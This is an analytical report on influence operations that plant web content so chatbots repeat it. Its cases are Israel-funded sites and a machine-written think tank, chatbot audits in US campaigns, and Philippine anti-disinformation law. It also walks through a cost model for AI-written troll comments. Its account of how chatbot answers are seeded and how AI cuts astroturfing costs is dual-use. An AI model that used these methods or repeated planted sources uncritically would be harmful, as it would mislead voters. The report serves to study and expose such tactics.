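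Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* reports that most of the sites average a few hundred unique visitors a month. The contract states that the sites are meant for machines; low traffic alone would be weak evidence of that. The firm kept publishing despite the low traffic, and the U.S. Department of Justice's register lists 16 filings of its material in July 2026 alone.

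Parscale told the Washington Examiner that its reporters had not "uncovered" anything, because his firm had declared the work in public filings. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false claims spread by Iran. He argued that putting accurate information into search and AI systems was "ethical and critical".

### Citations are not changed opinions

Drop Site, an American investigative outlet, published its tests of the sites in July 2026. It asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its first source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. Drop Site then asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, which presents Israel as committed to peace. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsor, but Perplexity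 and Copilot did not. A Perplexity spokeswoman replied that the product gives people links so they can read the originals and reach their own conclusions, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026).

In an earlier test, in March, the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. In April, Axios asked ChatGPT a question using language from one of the sites, and it cited none of them. The sites may reach some chatbots and not others, which would explain the different results. Copilot had also produced most of the links to Russia's Pravda sites when Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2025.

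The tests do not show whether Allyvia changed Perplexity's answer. Many American politicians and newspapers favour military cooperation with Israel, so Perplexity might have said yes without finding Allyvia. A proper test would ask the question many times with and without the site blocked, then compare the replies. The Paxpoint question also named the site, which few voters would do. It therefore tested whether chatbots report the sponsor of a site the user names, but did not measure how often people come across the site's pages.

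Drop Site also found that Common Crawl began saving the sites early in 2026. As with the Pravda articles in the same archive, this doesn't show that any model has learned from them.

Evidence about public opinion is even thinner, although the contract makes "sentiment movement" one measure of the firm's performance. In a Pew Research Center survey that Axios cited in April 2026, 60 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) quotes a complaint from Jerusalem to *Time* magazine that "Things have only gotten worse".

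This doesn't prove that the sites failed, because opinion might have fallen further without them. The wars in Gaza and Iran affected opinion far more than a few websites could. No one has published a comparison of people who read AI answers based on the sites with people who read other answers. Parscale's team told Axios that it was having success with popular AI systems but declined to provide data.

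### A think tank written by machines

Piro, the firm that sells "AI Story Optimization", also works for Israel through Havas. Since 6 August 2026, Piro has run the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website whose report titles resemble questions that people type into a chatbot, such as "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" The site also has an llms.txt file, a guide to its contents that language models can read easily.

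The *Guardian* counted 124 reports with more than 560,000 words in the first nine days, according to Gizmodo. A person writing 2,000 words a day would need more than a working year to write that much. For *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Responsible Statecraft ran twelve reports through GPTZero, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged eleven as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. Such programs make mistakes, but the speed of publication also suggests that AI wrote the reports. Piro is therefore probably using AI as cheap labour to write the reports and trying to influence AI answers with them.

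The Jerusalem Post (2026) found two work orders for Piro in the FARA filings. The larger, for $900,000, was mainly for video and included $400,000 for production. The smaller, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative", paid two monthly instalments of $50,000. The filings don't show how much of either went to Hanover, though the smaller order is the closer match.

Politico reported that ChatGPT cited Hanover when asked neutral questions. When the Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity whether the Israeli army was the most moral in the world, the answer relied heavily on Hanover. Claude and Gemini didn't cite the site, and Grok gave no sources. The Post's question nearly repeated one of Hanover's titles, which made a match more likely, but a real user could easily ask the same thing.

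### Candidates in the 2026 American midterms

By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns had begun trying to influence chatbots' answers, mostly by improving their own websites. Run For Something, a progressive group that backs candidates for local and state office, built a tool called CampSight after trying to find out what answers ChatGPT was giving about its 400 or so endorsed candidates. The group's technology chief, Jordan Haines, says in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* that chatbots sometimes omitted legitimate candidates in big statewide races. They cited local news more often than national news and rarely used articles behind a paywall. Asking the same question in another language produced different sources and answers, which matters for Filipinos who switch between English, Tagalog and Cebuano.

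Campaigns use CampSight to see the answers voters get about them from ChatGPT and Google's AI. Some then replace short position statements with detailed pages and lists of common questions. Haines, who helps run the tool, said voters on the doorstep now ask canvassers whether something they got from ChatGPT about a candidate is true. He has an interest in making the problem sound large, but his examples of candidates missing from AI answers are easier to believe than a general claim about influence, because a campaign can check them in a minute.

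Consultants have also measured what share of the sources in AI answers a candidate controls. *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* (Gehrke, 2026) describes an audit by the consultancy GPS Impact in the month before the March vote. Senator John Cornyn controlled about 20 per cent of the sources in AI answers about him, such as his campaign site and Senate pages. His Republican rival Ken Paxton controlled 19 per cent, although Paxton's campaign site had little besides donation requests and leftover dummy text in its code. On questions about issues, the shares were 33 per cent for Cornyn and 24 per cent for Paxton.

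For the Democrat James Talarico, 87 per cent of the sources were independent outlets, partly because much of his site's material on issues loaded in a way that is hard for AI systems to read. The audit treats this as a weakness, but it may be an advantage for voters, who get journalists' accounts of him instead of his own. The articles may also be very old. One of the most influential in answers about Cornyn was a magazine profile from June 2000.

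Both Democratic campaigns also had a "What Voters Need to Know" page that they barely linked to. Campaigns use these pages, known as redboxes, to signal their preferred messages to outside groups. AI summaries picked up both pages, so messages written for political allies reached voters.

Gehrke estimates that a ten-point rise in a campaign's share of citations would have brought it 72,000 extra impressions in a month. He starts from 1.2 million searches, assumes that 60 per cent of them produced an AI answer, and takes a tenth of the result. But he counts a source link as if the voter had read the campaign's message. Both the audit and the estimate come from people who advise campaigns for a living, and neither measures votes.

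The most quoted figure for the size of the market also comes from firms that gain if campaigns think they need help. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people put 650,000 political questions to chatbots each week. Evertune, which sells AI marketing, made the estimate for Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. Yet the number is small. Even if every question came from the United States, there would be about one a week for every 400 adults.

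Evertune also compared answers about Georgia's two Senate candidates. Chatbots returned repeatedly to Senator Jon Ossoff's pages, which Evertune called "detailed" and "clearly labeled", and less often to those of his Republican opponent, Mike Collins. In the Spanish test, too, the Socialists' well-organised websites seemed to help them. But Guerra and colleagues found no detectable gain from the page features that marketers recommend, while the standing of the site mattered a great deal. Ossoff is a sitting senator with a long public record, so the formatting of his pages may explain less of the difference than Evertune suggests.

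Sellers disagree about whether chatbots will tell voters which candidate to support. Evertune found that chatbots would not endorse a candidate, but Haines found them "surprisingly willing" to recommend one. The difference probably comes from how the questions were worded, as in earlier tests. When a NOTUS reporter asked ChatGPT whether moderate Republicans should support Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina, it called him "a poor fit".

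Most American campaigns were doing little of this six months before the vote, more than a dozen strategists told NOTUS. Pat Dennis, who runs the liberal group American Bridge, said, "Nobody has written that playbook yet." His group, however, had begun publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots could easily find. Two former analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign had also built Caucus AI, which records the answers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT give about candidates and the sources they use.

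### Where correction ends and deception begins

The mayor with the dismissed complaint could hire a GEO firm without doing anything wrong, or he could have the same firm create a "Cebu Court Monitor" that calls him the victim of a plot. To tell the two jobs apart, it helps to ask whether the page discloses its sponsor, whether its content is true, and whether it disguises its source.

| Material | Sponsor disclosed? | Content true? | Source disguised? |
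|---|---|---|---|
| Ossoff's campaign pages | Yes | One-sided, but easy to check against his record | No |
| Clock Tower X's sites | In the footer and in federal filings | Accurate facts mixed with contested claims | Yes, as separate organisations |
| Hanover Institute | In the footer, on its "about" page and in federal filings | Real sources, with a selective emphasis | Yes, as a think tank |
| Philippine advertising pages posing as news outlets | Usually not | Varies | Yes, as news outlets |

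Parscale's firm does disclose its sponsor, as he says in its defence, and Hanover also refuses to call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". A reader who scrolls down to the footer will know who paid, but someone who asks Perplexity a question sees a sentence and a link to Allyvia.org, without the footer. In Drop Site's test, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini included the sponsor in their answers when the question named Allyvia.org. Users who don't open the link see the disclosure only if the chatbot's answer includes it.

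Truth is the hardest of the three to judge, because a page can mislead without containing a false sentence. One article on Culturavia, another Clock Tower X site, argues that Israel shares American values because all its citizens can vote. The claim about citizens is true, but the article leaves out the Palestinians of the occupied West Bank, who live under Israeli military rule and cannot vote in Israeli elections. Other articles in the network are more openly contentious. One casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. Hanover sometimes contradicts the Israeli government. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has promoted the theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, but Hanover called the evidence for it "weak and full of exceptions".

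The question about disguise is the most useful of the three for AI answers. Israel's foreign ministry could publish every one of these articles on its own website. The separate names make sense only if the articles work better when readers, or chatbots, don't connect them with the ministry. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, called Hanover "a perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank. Before approving a page, a GEO client could ask himself whether he would mind if the chatbot began its answer with his name and the fact that he had paid. Ossoff would not mind, but the owner of a false news outlet in Cebu would.

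By this standard, Clock Tower X's sites are an influence operation, though a less hidden one than the fake accounts that InfinitUs ran in Manila. Parscale registered, filed his contracts and labelled his pages. The operation is still partly hidden because it uses a dozen invented identities and some chatbots drop the label.

### What the service would cost in Manila

FARA does not cover a Manila or Jakarta agency that works for a local politician, so there would be no filings like those that exposed Parscale. A researcher could learn more by asking such an agency for a quote. Reporters who posed as a client got Tal Hanan to demonstrate his fake accounts, and an agency that already offers GEO to hotels or banks might be just as willing to discuss a Senate race.

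Piro's fee of 50,000 dollars a month is about 2.8 million pesos, but a Philippine firm could charge far less. Local search optimisers already have most of the skills, and a content team like the one that charged 20,000 pesos a month in 2022 could probably write the articles with a chatbot. The expensive part would be a website reputable enough for chatbots to cite, and some Philippine agencies already own one.

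## Laws, account bans and fact-checking tools

Philippine election rules cover posts, advertisements and videos, so an agency that a senator paid to make ChatGPT give more favourable answers about the senator would probably break none of them. Most other defences have the same gap, because governments and platforms designed them to find fake accounts and false posts.

### The election commission's rules for 2025

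In September 2024 the Commission on Elections issued Resolution 11064, its rules on social media and AI for the 2025 campaign. It banned deepfakes meant to mislead voters, as well as "false amplifiers" such as fake accounts and bots that spread disinformation about a candidate. Candidates had to register their official accounts and websites and disclose any use of AI in their campaign material. Misuse was an election offence, punishable by up to six years in prison.

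The commission depended on the platforms to remove what it found. According to the EU Election Observation Mission, it sent Meta 1,326 removal requests during the campaign, and Meta approved 94 per cent of them within 24 hours. The requests were few compared with the thousands of comments that one firm, Comm&Sense, posted in Operation High Five. Most of those comments only praised or mocked a politician, so an official could hardly have reported them as false.

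The EU observers doubted that the commission had the power to write such rules. Congress had not changed the election statutes since 2022, so the commission introduced substantive new rules on AI and digital campaigning by resolution. The observers called this "regulatory overreach" that arguably amounted to making law without the legislature, although most of the people they consulted liked the rules. An agency facing charges could argue in court that the commission had no authority to create the offence. Opponents had already challenged another of its resolutions, on online voting from abroad, in the Supreme Court.

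The rules cover account operators and people who make deepfakes, but not articles on an agency's own news site. Campaigning must also stop just before the vote, yet 54 political advertisements worth 9 million pesos were still running on Facebook on 10 and 11 May. An advertisement at least has a payer and an end date, whereas an article published in March can appear in a chatbot's answer on election day without anyone doing anything that day. In a Pulse Asia survey, 11 per cent of voters said they had settled on their senators on election day.

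### What the House passed in June 2026

In May 2026 the director of the National Bureau of Investigation, Melvin Matibag, said his agents had "no legal basis" to go after troll farms. *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes* (Escosio, 2026) reports that the bureau had taken down more than 2,000 fake accounts under Matibag with Meta's help. The bureau could charge people who used such accounts for financial or romance scams, but no law prohibited running them for a politician.

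The House of Representatives approved the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, House Bill 9465, on 3 June by 286 votes to three, with seven abstentions. Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026) lists troll farms, bot networks and foreign-backed operations among the bill's targets. Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026) quotes the wording from the second reading a week earlier. *Responding to disinformation can't mean giving the government a mandate* (2026), published by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, gives a lawyer's reading of the approved bill.

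| Who | What the bill forbids or requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Publishing, spreading, financing, directing or materially assisting falsehoods that are meant to do the public verifiable harm or to seriously endanger national security | 6 to 12 years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 2 million pesos |
| Platforms | Opening a local office, disclosing paid campaigns, reporting yearly, and giving the government access to internal data | Fines of 1 to 10 million pesos, and up to 6 per cent of yearly revenue for the largest |
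| Government agencies | Correcting their own misleading statements within a reasonable time | None |

The words "financing" and "directing" matter most for disinformation-for-hire because they could put a strategist or a client in prison, whereas earlier enforcement mostly removed operators' accounts. It is hard to prove what a client knew. Politicians in the 2018 study left the details to their strategists, and many preferred not to hear them. If prosecutors had to show that a client knew a claim was false, they could not convict such a politician. According to Human Rights Watch, "reckless disregard" for the truth is also enough, and a politician who deliberately avoids reading his own campaign's posts might meet that test. Critics of the bill single out this phrase as open to abuse, but without it the bill would probably miss most of the people who pay for disinformation.

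The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. The harm must be "material" and "concrete", such as a risk to life, measurable economic loss or the obstruction of public services. A false report of a bank collapse would qualify, but the doctored clips in which Vice Ganda seemed to endorse twelve extra Senate candidates probably would not, and those clips are much closer to what campaigns buy. The bill also exempts satire, so the makers of the Len-Len skits would have a ready defence.

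Cepeda (2026) reported in *Fake news bill in Philippines* that the bill was stalled in the Senate on 10 August because the committee responsible had lacked a chairman since the Senate leadership changed in June. On 2 September, CIVICUS described the bill as still awaiting Senate approval.

### Who decides what is false

Supporters say the state cannot stand by while organised liars do damage, and that the bill leaves ordinary speech alone. It protects satire, criticism of officials, investigative reporting, whistleblowing and academic work. People who share a false post commit no offence unless prosecutors prove they knowingly took a material part in a campaign. The bill's principal author, House majority leader Sandro Marcos, is the president's son. In July he called the concerns about censorship "actually very valid" and denied wanting to censor.

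Sixty-seven newsrooms and more than 80 journalists signed a statement against the bill. They object mainly that officials, whom the press often investigates, would help decide what is false. Josalee Deinla, the lawyer CIVICUS interviewed, says most of the safeguards work only as defences once an investigation has begun. An accused person could be arrested, run up legal bills and lose months of work before a court agreed that the article was journalism. She also says the bill threatens speakers with prison but platforms only with administrative penalties.

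*How the anti-disinformation bill poses a danger to press freedom*, from the Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility in Manila, cites a warning that the bill would increase the penalty for a "media personality". That clause may be meant for hired influencers, but it would also cover television reporters.

The critics can point to how officials have used existing laws. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center told Cepeda that the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 also set a demanding test of intent, and that the authorities have since used it against government critics. The EU observers recorded a case from the 2025 election in which a municipal candidate said publicly that someone might hack the counting machines. The commission, which was the subject of his claim and would also have had to judge it, filed a cyber libel complaint against him and suspended his proclamation after he won.

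The bill covers people who finance and direct campaigns, although critics also complain that it punishes the "small fry" and ignores the networks behind them. The small fry may still make up most of the cases, because prosecutors will find it easier to identify a vlogger with a public page than a client who paid cash through a middleman.

### Legislative opportunism

Political scientists call it legislative opportunism when governments use public alarm about fake news to pass laws that extend their control. Putra (2024), in *Fake news and disinformation in Southeast Asia*, takes the idea from Janjira Sombatpoonsiri and Dien Nguyen An Luong, who studied Cambodia, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam. Fulcrum's *In Southeast Asia, Regulatory Overreach No Silver Bullet to Internet Woes* criticizes the region's internet laws on the same grounds. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for area studies,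 count 91 fake-news laws that governments worldwide enacted or amended between 2019 and 2023, though not all of them were opportunistic.

The Philippine bill partly fits the pattern. Its author's family was the main beneficiary of covert campaigning in 2022, and according to CMFR the House took up the bill on the day it was submitted, before the text was online. But the four governments in the original study had little to fear from elections, while the Marcos family could lose the presidency in 2028. Sara Duterte has announced that she is running, and if she won, she would inherit powers drafted by a Marcos. The family's motives are hard to prove, and the powers matter more to a journalist than the reasons for creating them.

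Some supporters compare the bill with Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods. Jonathan Corpus Ong, who co-wrote the 2018 study and now runs Sigla, rejects the comparison because the political setting is so different.

Rival Senate bills would go further. One would create a Digital Media Integrity Council, made up mostly of executive agencies, that could order content removed within 48 hours (CMFR). Another would let a Justice Department office block or take down material harmful to "national interests" (Deinla). Press freedom groups worry about vague definitions across the whole package (Chua, 2026, *More moves to regulate online disinformation*).

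Takedown orders would affect chatbots more than anything in the House bill, since a chatbot cannot retrieve a page that has been taken down. An official could order the removal of a "Cebu Court Monitor" that a mayor had set up to clear his name. The official could also order the removal of the only newspaper story about the complaint against that mayor, and a search might then find only the mayor's own page. Removing one post from Facebook rarely has this effect, because a story there has many copies and commenters. In a small town's data void, a single order could change the answer a chatbot gives every voter.

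### Does the bill cover pages written for chatbots?

The House bill's AI clause covers only undisclosed AI-generated images, video and audio that are meant to mislead, not AI-written text. If a firm filled a false news site with articles from ChatGPT, prosecutors would have to rely on the general offence, which requires falsity, intent and harm. That offence would not cover a slanted page made up of true statements.

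The bill also contains little about chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Media Anti-False Information Act (HB 9465) including content moderation regulation* lists the affected services as social platforms, search engines, messaging, cloud storage and telecoms. The bill could cover Google's AI Overviews as part of a search engine, and a lawyer might argue that ChatGPT is also a search engine when it searches the web. Even then, the duty to disclose paid campaigns would help little. Facebook knows who bought an advertisement because the buyer paid Facebook, but OpenAI receives no money from an agency whose article ChatGPT quotes.

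### What AI companies can stop

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning and election interference. Anthropic relaxed its rules in September 2025 to allow ordinary political writing but kept its bans on deceptive campaigns and voter targeting. Both companies can enforce their rules because they can see what customers type.

When OpenAI banned the High Five accounts, the firm behind them lost its writing tool and was publicly named, but the same people apparently tried to regain access. Part of the Chinese network behind Nine-emdash Line kept posting on X after its own ban. A banned firm can also switch to a model that no company monitors. Bans therefore raise the cost of using AI as cheap labour, though probably not by much, and do nothing about planted material.

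Social media bans leave a similar gap. YouTube disabled the accounts of SMNI, the broadcaster owned by the detained preacher and Senate candidate Apollo Quiboloy, in February 2025, and Facebook suspended its accounts in March, according to *Newsrooms reinforce fight vs disinfo with AI tools* (Chua, 2025). SMNI's television channel was still on air in April, when the EU observers found that it clearly favoured Rodrigo Duterte's party. The bans took away part of SMNI's audience, but it kept producing material, and a chatbot could cite anything it published on an open website.

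While Meta was approving nearly all of the commission's requests, the government had much less success with YouTube. Ronda (2026), in *DICT slams YouTube’s snub of anti-fake news efforts*, reports that Henry Aguda, the information and communications technology secretary, complained that YouTube kept ignoring requests to remove false and harmful content. His frustration is understandable, but a platform that refuses some government requests also offers protection if officials misuse them.

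Chatbot companies have handled election questions mainly by referring people to other sources. Before the 2024 American election, ChatGPT directed voters who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, and OpenAI counted about a million of these referrals in the final month. That year Google had Gemini decline most election questions. Researchers who tested Gemini in 2026 got answers about voting, but some used the developer interface, where the app's restrictions may not apply.

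Referring voters to an official source works when one exists. The Philippine commission has a precinct finder, and a chatbot could link to it. There is no equivalent for questions about the candidates. The EU observers found that the lack of central, accessible information about candidates made it harder for voters to choose. A chatbot that refused to discuss a race for mayor would have no better source to offer the voter.

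AI companies could exclude planted pages directly by filtering the sources their chatbots use, but they do this unevenly, and Russian state media still appear in chatbot answers in Europe. In the Philippines, a company would have to decide whether to treat a site run by a PR consultancy as a legitimate news source. This raises the critics' question about who decides what is false, except that the decision would fall to a private company abroad instead of the state. A vlogger who loses a Facebook page knows it has been removed, but a small newspaper may never find out that ChatGPT's search has stopped using it.

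### Making clients declare the work

Clock Tower X's filings under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act disclosed what it had promised Israel, including "GPT framing" of ChatGPT's answers, and how much it was paid. This disclosure did not require anyone to rule on whether its articles were true. The filings don't include enough detail for outsiders to tell what the websites cost.

A Philippine candidate must report contributions and spending within 30 days after the election, which is too late to inform voters. The legal spending limits also encourage false reports. Since 1991, they have been three pesos per voter, or five for independents. In a town of 40,000 voters, a party's candidate for mayor may spend 120,000 pesos. At 2022 prices, one content team for three months and twenty posts by small TikTok influencers would cost at least 160,000 pesos. Several candidates told EU observers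 that the limits kept them from reporting honestly.

A rule on paid work to change AI answers would have to name that service, because an agency could otherwise bill it as web design. The rule could start with "paying anyone to change an AI system's answers about a candidate" and exempt the candidate's own labelled website. Both the agency and the candidate should have to file, because campaigns pay in cash through intermediaries. The American law works by putting the duty on the hired firm.

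The most useful part of a filing would be the list of web addresses. Chatbots usually link to the pages they retrieve, so a reporter could check the links in a hundred answers against the list in an afternoon. The rule would also need to require a label in the main text of each page, because chatbots can more easily miss one in the footer. In the tests of Israel's sites, some chatbots included the sponsor's name in their answers and others left it out.

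Timing is the hardest part to regulate. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that a person is not a candidate until the campaign period begins, so the spending limits do not apply before then. But a page that has had months to gain standing with search engines is more useful than one published in the last week. Congress would have to count work done before the campaign toward the limits, perhaps from the day a politician declares their candidacy.

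Agencies that already hide their work would not file voluntarily. But a prosecutor who found an undeclared contract would only have to show that money changed hands for an unreported service, which is far easier than proving that someone knowingly spread a lie to cause public harm. Press groups have asked for something similar. NUJP, the national journalists' union, published a list of alternatives to the bill that includes regulating the financing of influence-for-hire and requiring independent audits of platforms. The commission's finance office would need more staff to enforce any of this, since EU observers found the office short of resources in 2025.

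### Fact-checkers' own chatbots

Philippine newsrooms have built chatbots that do not depend on the open web. Rappler's chatbot, Rai, answers from Rappler's own reporting and data and guides users to election explainers. VERA Files put a fact-checking bot called VERA on Facebook Messenger after trying a tipline on the messaging app Viber. Its website now links to an AI tool named SEEK, though it is less clear how SEEK chooses its sources.

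Limiting a chatbot to one newsroom's archive keeps out almost all planted pages, since an agency would have to get its story past an editor first. But the chatbot can then answer only about what the newsroom has covered. Someone who asks about a provincial board candidate whom Rappler has never written about should get no answer, or be told that there isn't one. The archive also reflects the newsroom's choices about what to cover. Many Duterte supporters regard Rappler as hostile and would not ask its chatbot anything.

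It is unclear how many people use any of these tools. A voter has to know that Rai exists and choose it over the chatbot on her phone, and people who do that probably already trust Rappler. VERA is better placed to reach voters, because Filipinos who see a rumour on Facebook can ask about it in Messenger without leaving Meta's apps.

Fact-checkers may do more good through other companies' chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers they traced in leading models came from failing to find the right page, and a published correction gives the search something to find. A short page in Cebuano on a local rumour might have few readers and still change what ChatGPT tells people in the province. The election commission could do the same for candidates by publishing a plain web page with each candidate's record. Most of its Facebook posts drew little response in 2025, averaging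 about 400 reactions excluding six popular ones, but chatbots could use the web page even if few people read it.

Some publishers block AI companies' web crawlers because a chatbot that summarises a fact-check may keep readers from visiting their sites. If reputable outlets block the crawlers and an agency's false news site does not, the chatbot has fewer good sources to set against the bad one.

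### Fewer people watching

The people best placed to notice such changes have lost money and tools. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following posts across Facebook, and announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Its Philippine fact-checking programme was still running "for now" in June 2025, according to Chua. American funding cuts hit the Manila office of Internews, the organisation behind the study of covert spending in 2022. The Influence Industry Project notes that the office also published a monthly newsletter tracking influence operations.

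The House bill would restore some access to platform data, but mainly for the government and not for the academics who used CrowdTangle. It would require platforms to open their internal data for "oversight and audits". Human Rights Watch found no safeguards for personal information in that clause, so an official could see who ran a page critical of the government.

No company offers anything like CrowdTangle for chatbot answers, but researchers can build a rough substitute because anyone can question a chatbot. The Abu Dhabi experiment with invented subjects cost about a thousand dollars. A university department could ask several chatbots about a few dozen local races every week, in English, Tagalog and Cebuano, and keep the links they cite. It would have to start well before a campaign to have earlier answers for comparison.

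## What the industry is likely to do next

Philippine firms that sell influence operations will probably use AI mainly to do their existing work more cheaply, at least until the presidential election due on 8 May 2028. A few, most likely agencies that already run news websites, will also charge clients to change chatbots' answers. Freelancers who write comments for a daily wage are the most at risk of losing work.

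### Who gains and who loses

How people in the industry are paid affects what they would use AI for. According to VERA Files, clients usually pay strategists a lump sum per project. Strategists pay influencers by reach and engagement, and pay account operators a fixed daily rate for a quota of posts or comments. A strategist therefore keeps whatever she saves on labour. An operator who lets a chatbot write her comments earns the same pay for less work until her manager raises the quota.

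The table lists broker-influencers separately. They recruit other influencers and deal with campaigns on their behalf, as Georgina did around 2016 and vlogger collectives in Laoag did in 2025.

| Role | What AI replaces | What becomes more valuable | What they could sell next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategists | Reading public reaction, drafting pitches and plans | Contacts and discretion | Audits of what chatbots tell voters |
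| Broker-influencers | Scripts, captions, editing, translation | A known face and a local reputation | One campaign video in several Philippine languages |
| Operators of disguised news pages | Staff writers | An old website that search engines already rank | Articles for chatbots to cite |
| Account operators | Writing comments and rewording copied text | Old accounts that look real | Ready-made accounts |

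Besides saving wages, strategists can use AI to give influencers more detailed instructions. Most campaigns in 2022 gave only vague ones, but a chatbot could now turn one plan into fifty briefs, each written for a particular influencer's style. Gaw and colleagues called the campaigns' use of influencers "rudimentary" and warned that it would do more harm once campaigns became better at it.

The bigger threat to strategists is that clients may stop needing them. Gaw and colleagues found that campaigns could already approach well-known influencers directly, without a PR firm. A campaign that can also get a chatbot to draft its plan has one more reason to skip the agency. It would still want a strategist who knows things no chatbot could find out, such as that a rival's star influencer is angry about late payments. An audit of AI answers would also give strategists something new to show clients,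 the way Grace showed them her trending hashtag.

Influencers who never show their faces are the easiest to replace with AI. Followers of a quote page or a joke page don't know who runs it, so a machine can run it just as well. PressOne.PH found that one AI-made video from Kwentong Bubwit, one of the pages that depict politicians as babies, drew more than a million views in January 2026. Influencers who appear on camera are harder to replace because campaigns pay them to seem sincere. They can also host rallies and go door to door.

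AI translation could widen the market for the people who remain in the industry. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants, around the 2024 elections there for *Generative Propaganda* (2025). They found that AI was most useful for working across languages and formats and for avoiding detection. A Manila vlogger could use it to reach Cebuano speakers without hiring a translator, though local vloggers would still know their communities better.

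Influencers have little reason to write for chatbots while platforms pay them for views. The Influence Industry Project cites a Rappler estimate that YouTubers earned up to 20,000 pesos a day from pro-Duterte content after his arrest. They would normally earn nothing from a chatbot's summary of the same videos.

The operators of disguised news pages have the strongest reason to target chatbots. AI lets them fill a website at lower cost and with less risk of exposure. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), an early forecast, pointed out that models write long articles in seconds, so an operation no longer needs to hire writers who might expose it.

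Facebook's advertising rules give agencies another reason to publish on websites. DFRLab describes a page called Ilahad, promoted by the same accounts that attacked left-wing activists in 2026. Facebook took down one of the page's advertisements because it lacked a political label, which would have revealed who ran the page. An agency can publish an article on its own website without such a label, and a chatbot can find it. Some of these agencies also own the kind of long-established site that did best in the Abu Dhabi experiment.

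Automation has already reached the account operators' work. In May, the spokesperson of the Philippine armed forces said that foreign-backed campaigns had moved beyond manually run troll farms to automated "botnets" (Daily Tribune, 2026). But the change is far from complete. The domestic network that DFRLab exposed was still pasting identical comments in April 2026, even though any chatbot could have reworded them for free. Junior staff in politicians' offices are less likely to be replaced than freelancers because they post for no extra pay.

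### The cost of 10,000 comments

Published figures for operators' pay in the Philippines vary widely. Freedom House, an American watchdog, reported pay of at least 500 pesos a day in 2017, according to *Watchdog* (2017). GMA News' *PHL online troll earns between P30,000-P70,000 a month, leader bares* gives 30,000 pesos a month for beginners and 50,000 to 70,000 for senior staff. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported up to 1,000 dollars a month, or about 56,000 pesos.

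Quotas vary too. A paid troll called Sharon, whose story appears in the AI Incident Database, had to make at least 150 shares a day, while InfinitUs expected 700 to 1,000 comments and shares a month. The low-pay case below uses 500 pesos a day and Sharon's quota, which works out to 3.3 pesos per comment. The high-pay case uses 30,000 pesos a month and 1,000 items, or 30 pesos per comment. The higher figure is close to the 28 to 40 pesos that the Chinese embassy seems to have paid InfinitUs. The lower one is probably too low, because sharing a post takes less time than writing a comment.

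Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out what a propagandist pays when a model writes drafts and a person approves them. In simplified notation:

cost per usable comment = (c ÷ s + m) ÷ u

Here c is the cost of a comment written by a person, s is how many times faster she can check a draft than write one, m is the model's charge per draft, and u is the share of drafts good enough to post. The example assumes the following:

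- The model costs 10 dollars per million tokens, the word fragments that developers bill for. This is an assumed round figure, since prices differ greatly between models.
- Each draft uses 400 tokens. The comment itself takes 40, as in Musser's model, and the rest covers instructions and any reasoning the model does before it answers.
- Half the drafts are usable, so the firm needs 20,000.
- Checking a draft is five times as fast as writing a comment.
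- A dollar is worth 56 pesos.

| Cost in pesos | Low-pay case | High-pay case |
|---|---|---|
| People write all 10,000 comments | 33,300 | 300,000 |
| Model writes 20,000 drafts | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| People check the drafts | 13,300 | 120,000 |
| Total with the model | 17,800 | 124,500 |
| Saving | 15,500 | 175,500 |

The firm would save roughly half. Musser estimated savings of up to 70 per cent for a highly reliable model, and found that a model pays for itself even if only about a quarter of its drafts are usable. The price of the model matters more where wages are low. The drafts would have cost up to 27,000 pesos at the 60 dollars per million tokens that Musser used for GPT-4 in 2023, and a firm paying wages of 500 pesos a day might have saved nothing.

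Some campaigns could skip the checking. Comments like those in Operation High Five hardly need an editor, and 10,000 unchecked drafts would cost about 2,200 pesos. But the operators' wages also cover switching accounts and posting, which a language model does not do by itself. Unless the firm has software to post the comments, it will save less than the table shows.

Fake accounts may well cost more than the text they post. In the Information Professionals Association's *Why crafty Internet trolls in the Philippines may be coming*, an operator says he needs one SIM card per account and 15 days to make the characters look real before they post anything political. His social media manager carried almost 1,000 SIM cards. At 150 comments per account, 10,000 comments require 67 accounts. Paying one beginner to tend them for half a month would cost 15,000 pesos, more than three times as much as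 generating the comments with the model.

Cheaper comments may not keep a firm in business if its clients are paying for trust and reach. In the low-pay case, the saving would buy one TikTok post from an influencer at 2022 prices, or perhaps three from a cheaper one. Comments also do little without an audience, as High Five showed. A vlogger can charge for her neighbours' trust in her, which a firm can't mass-produce.

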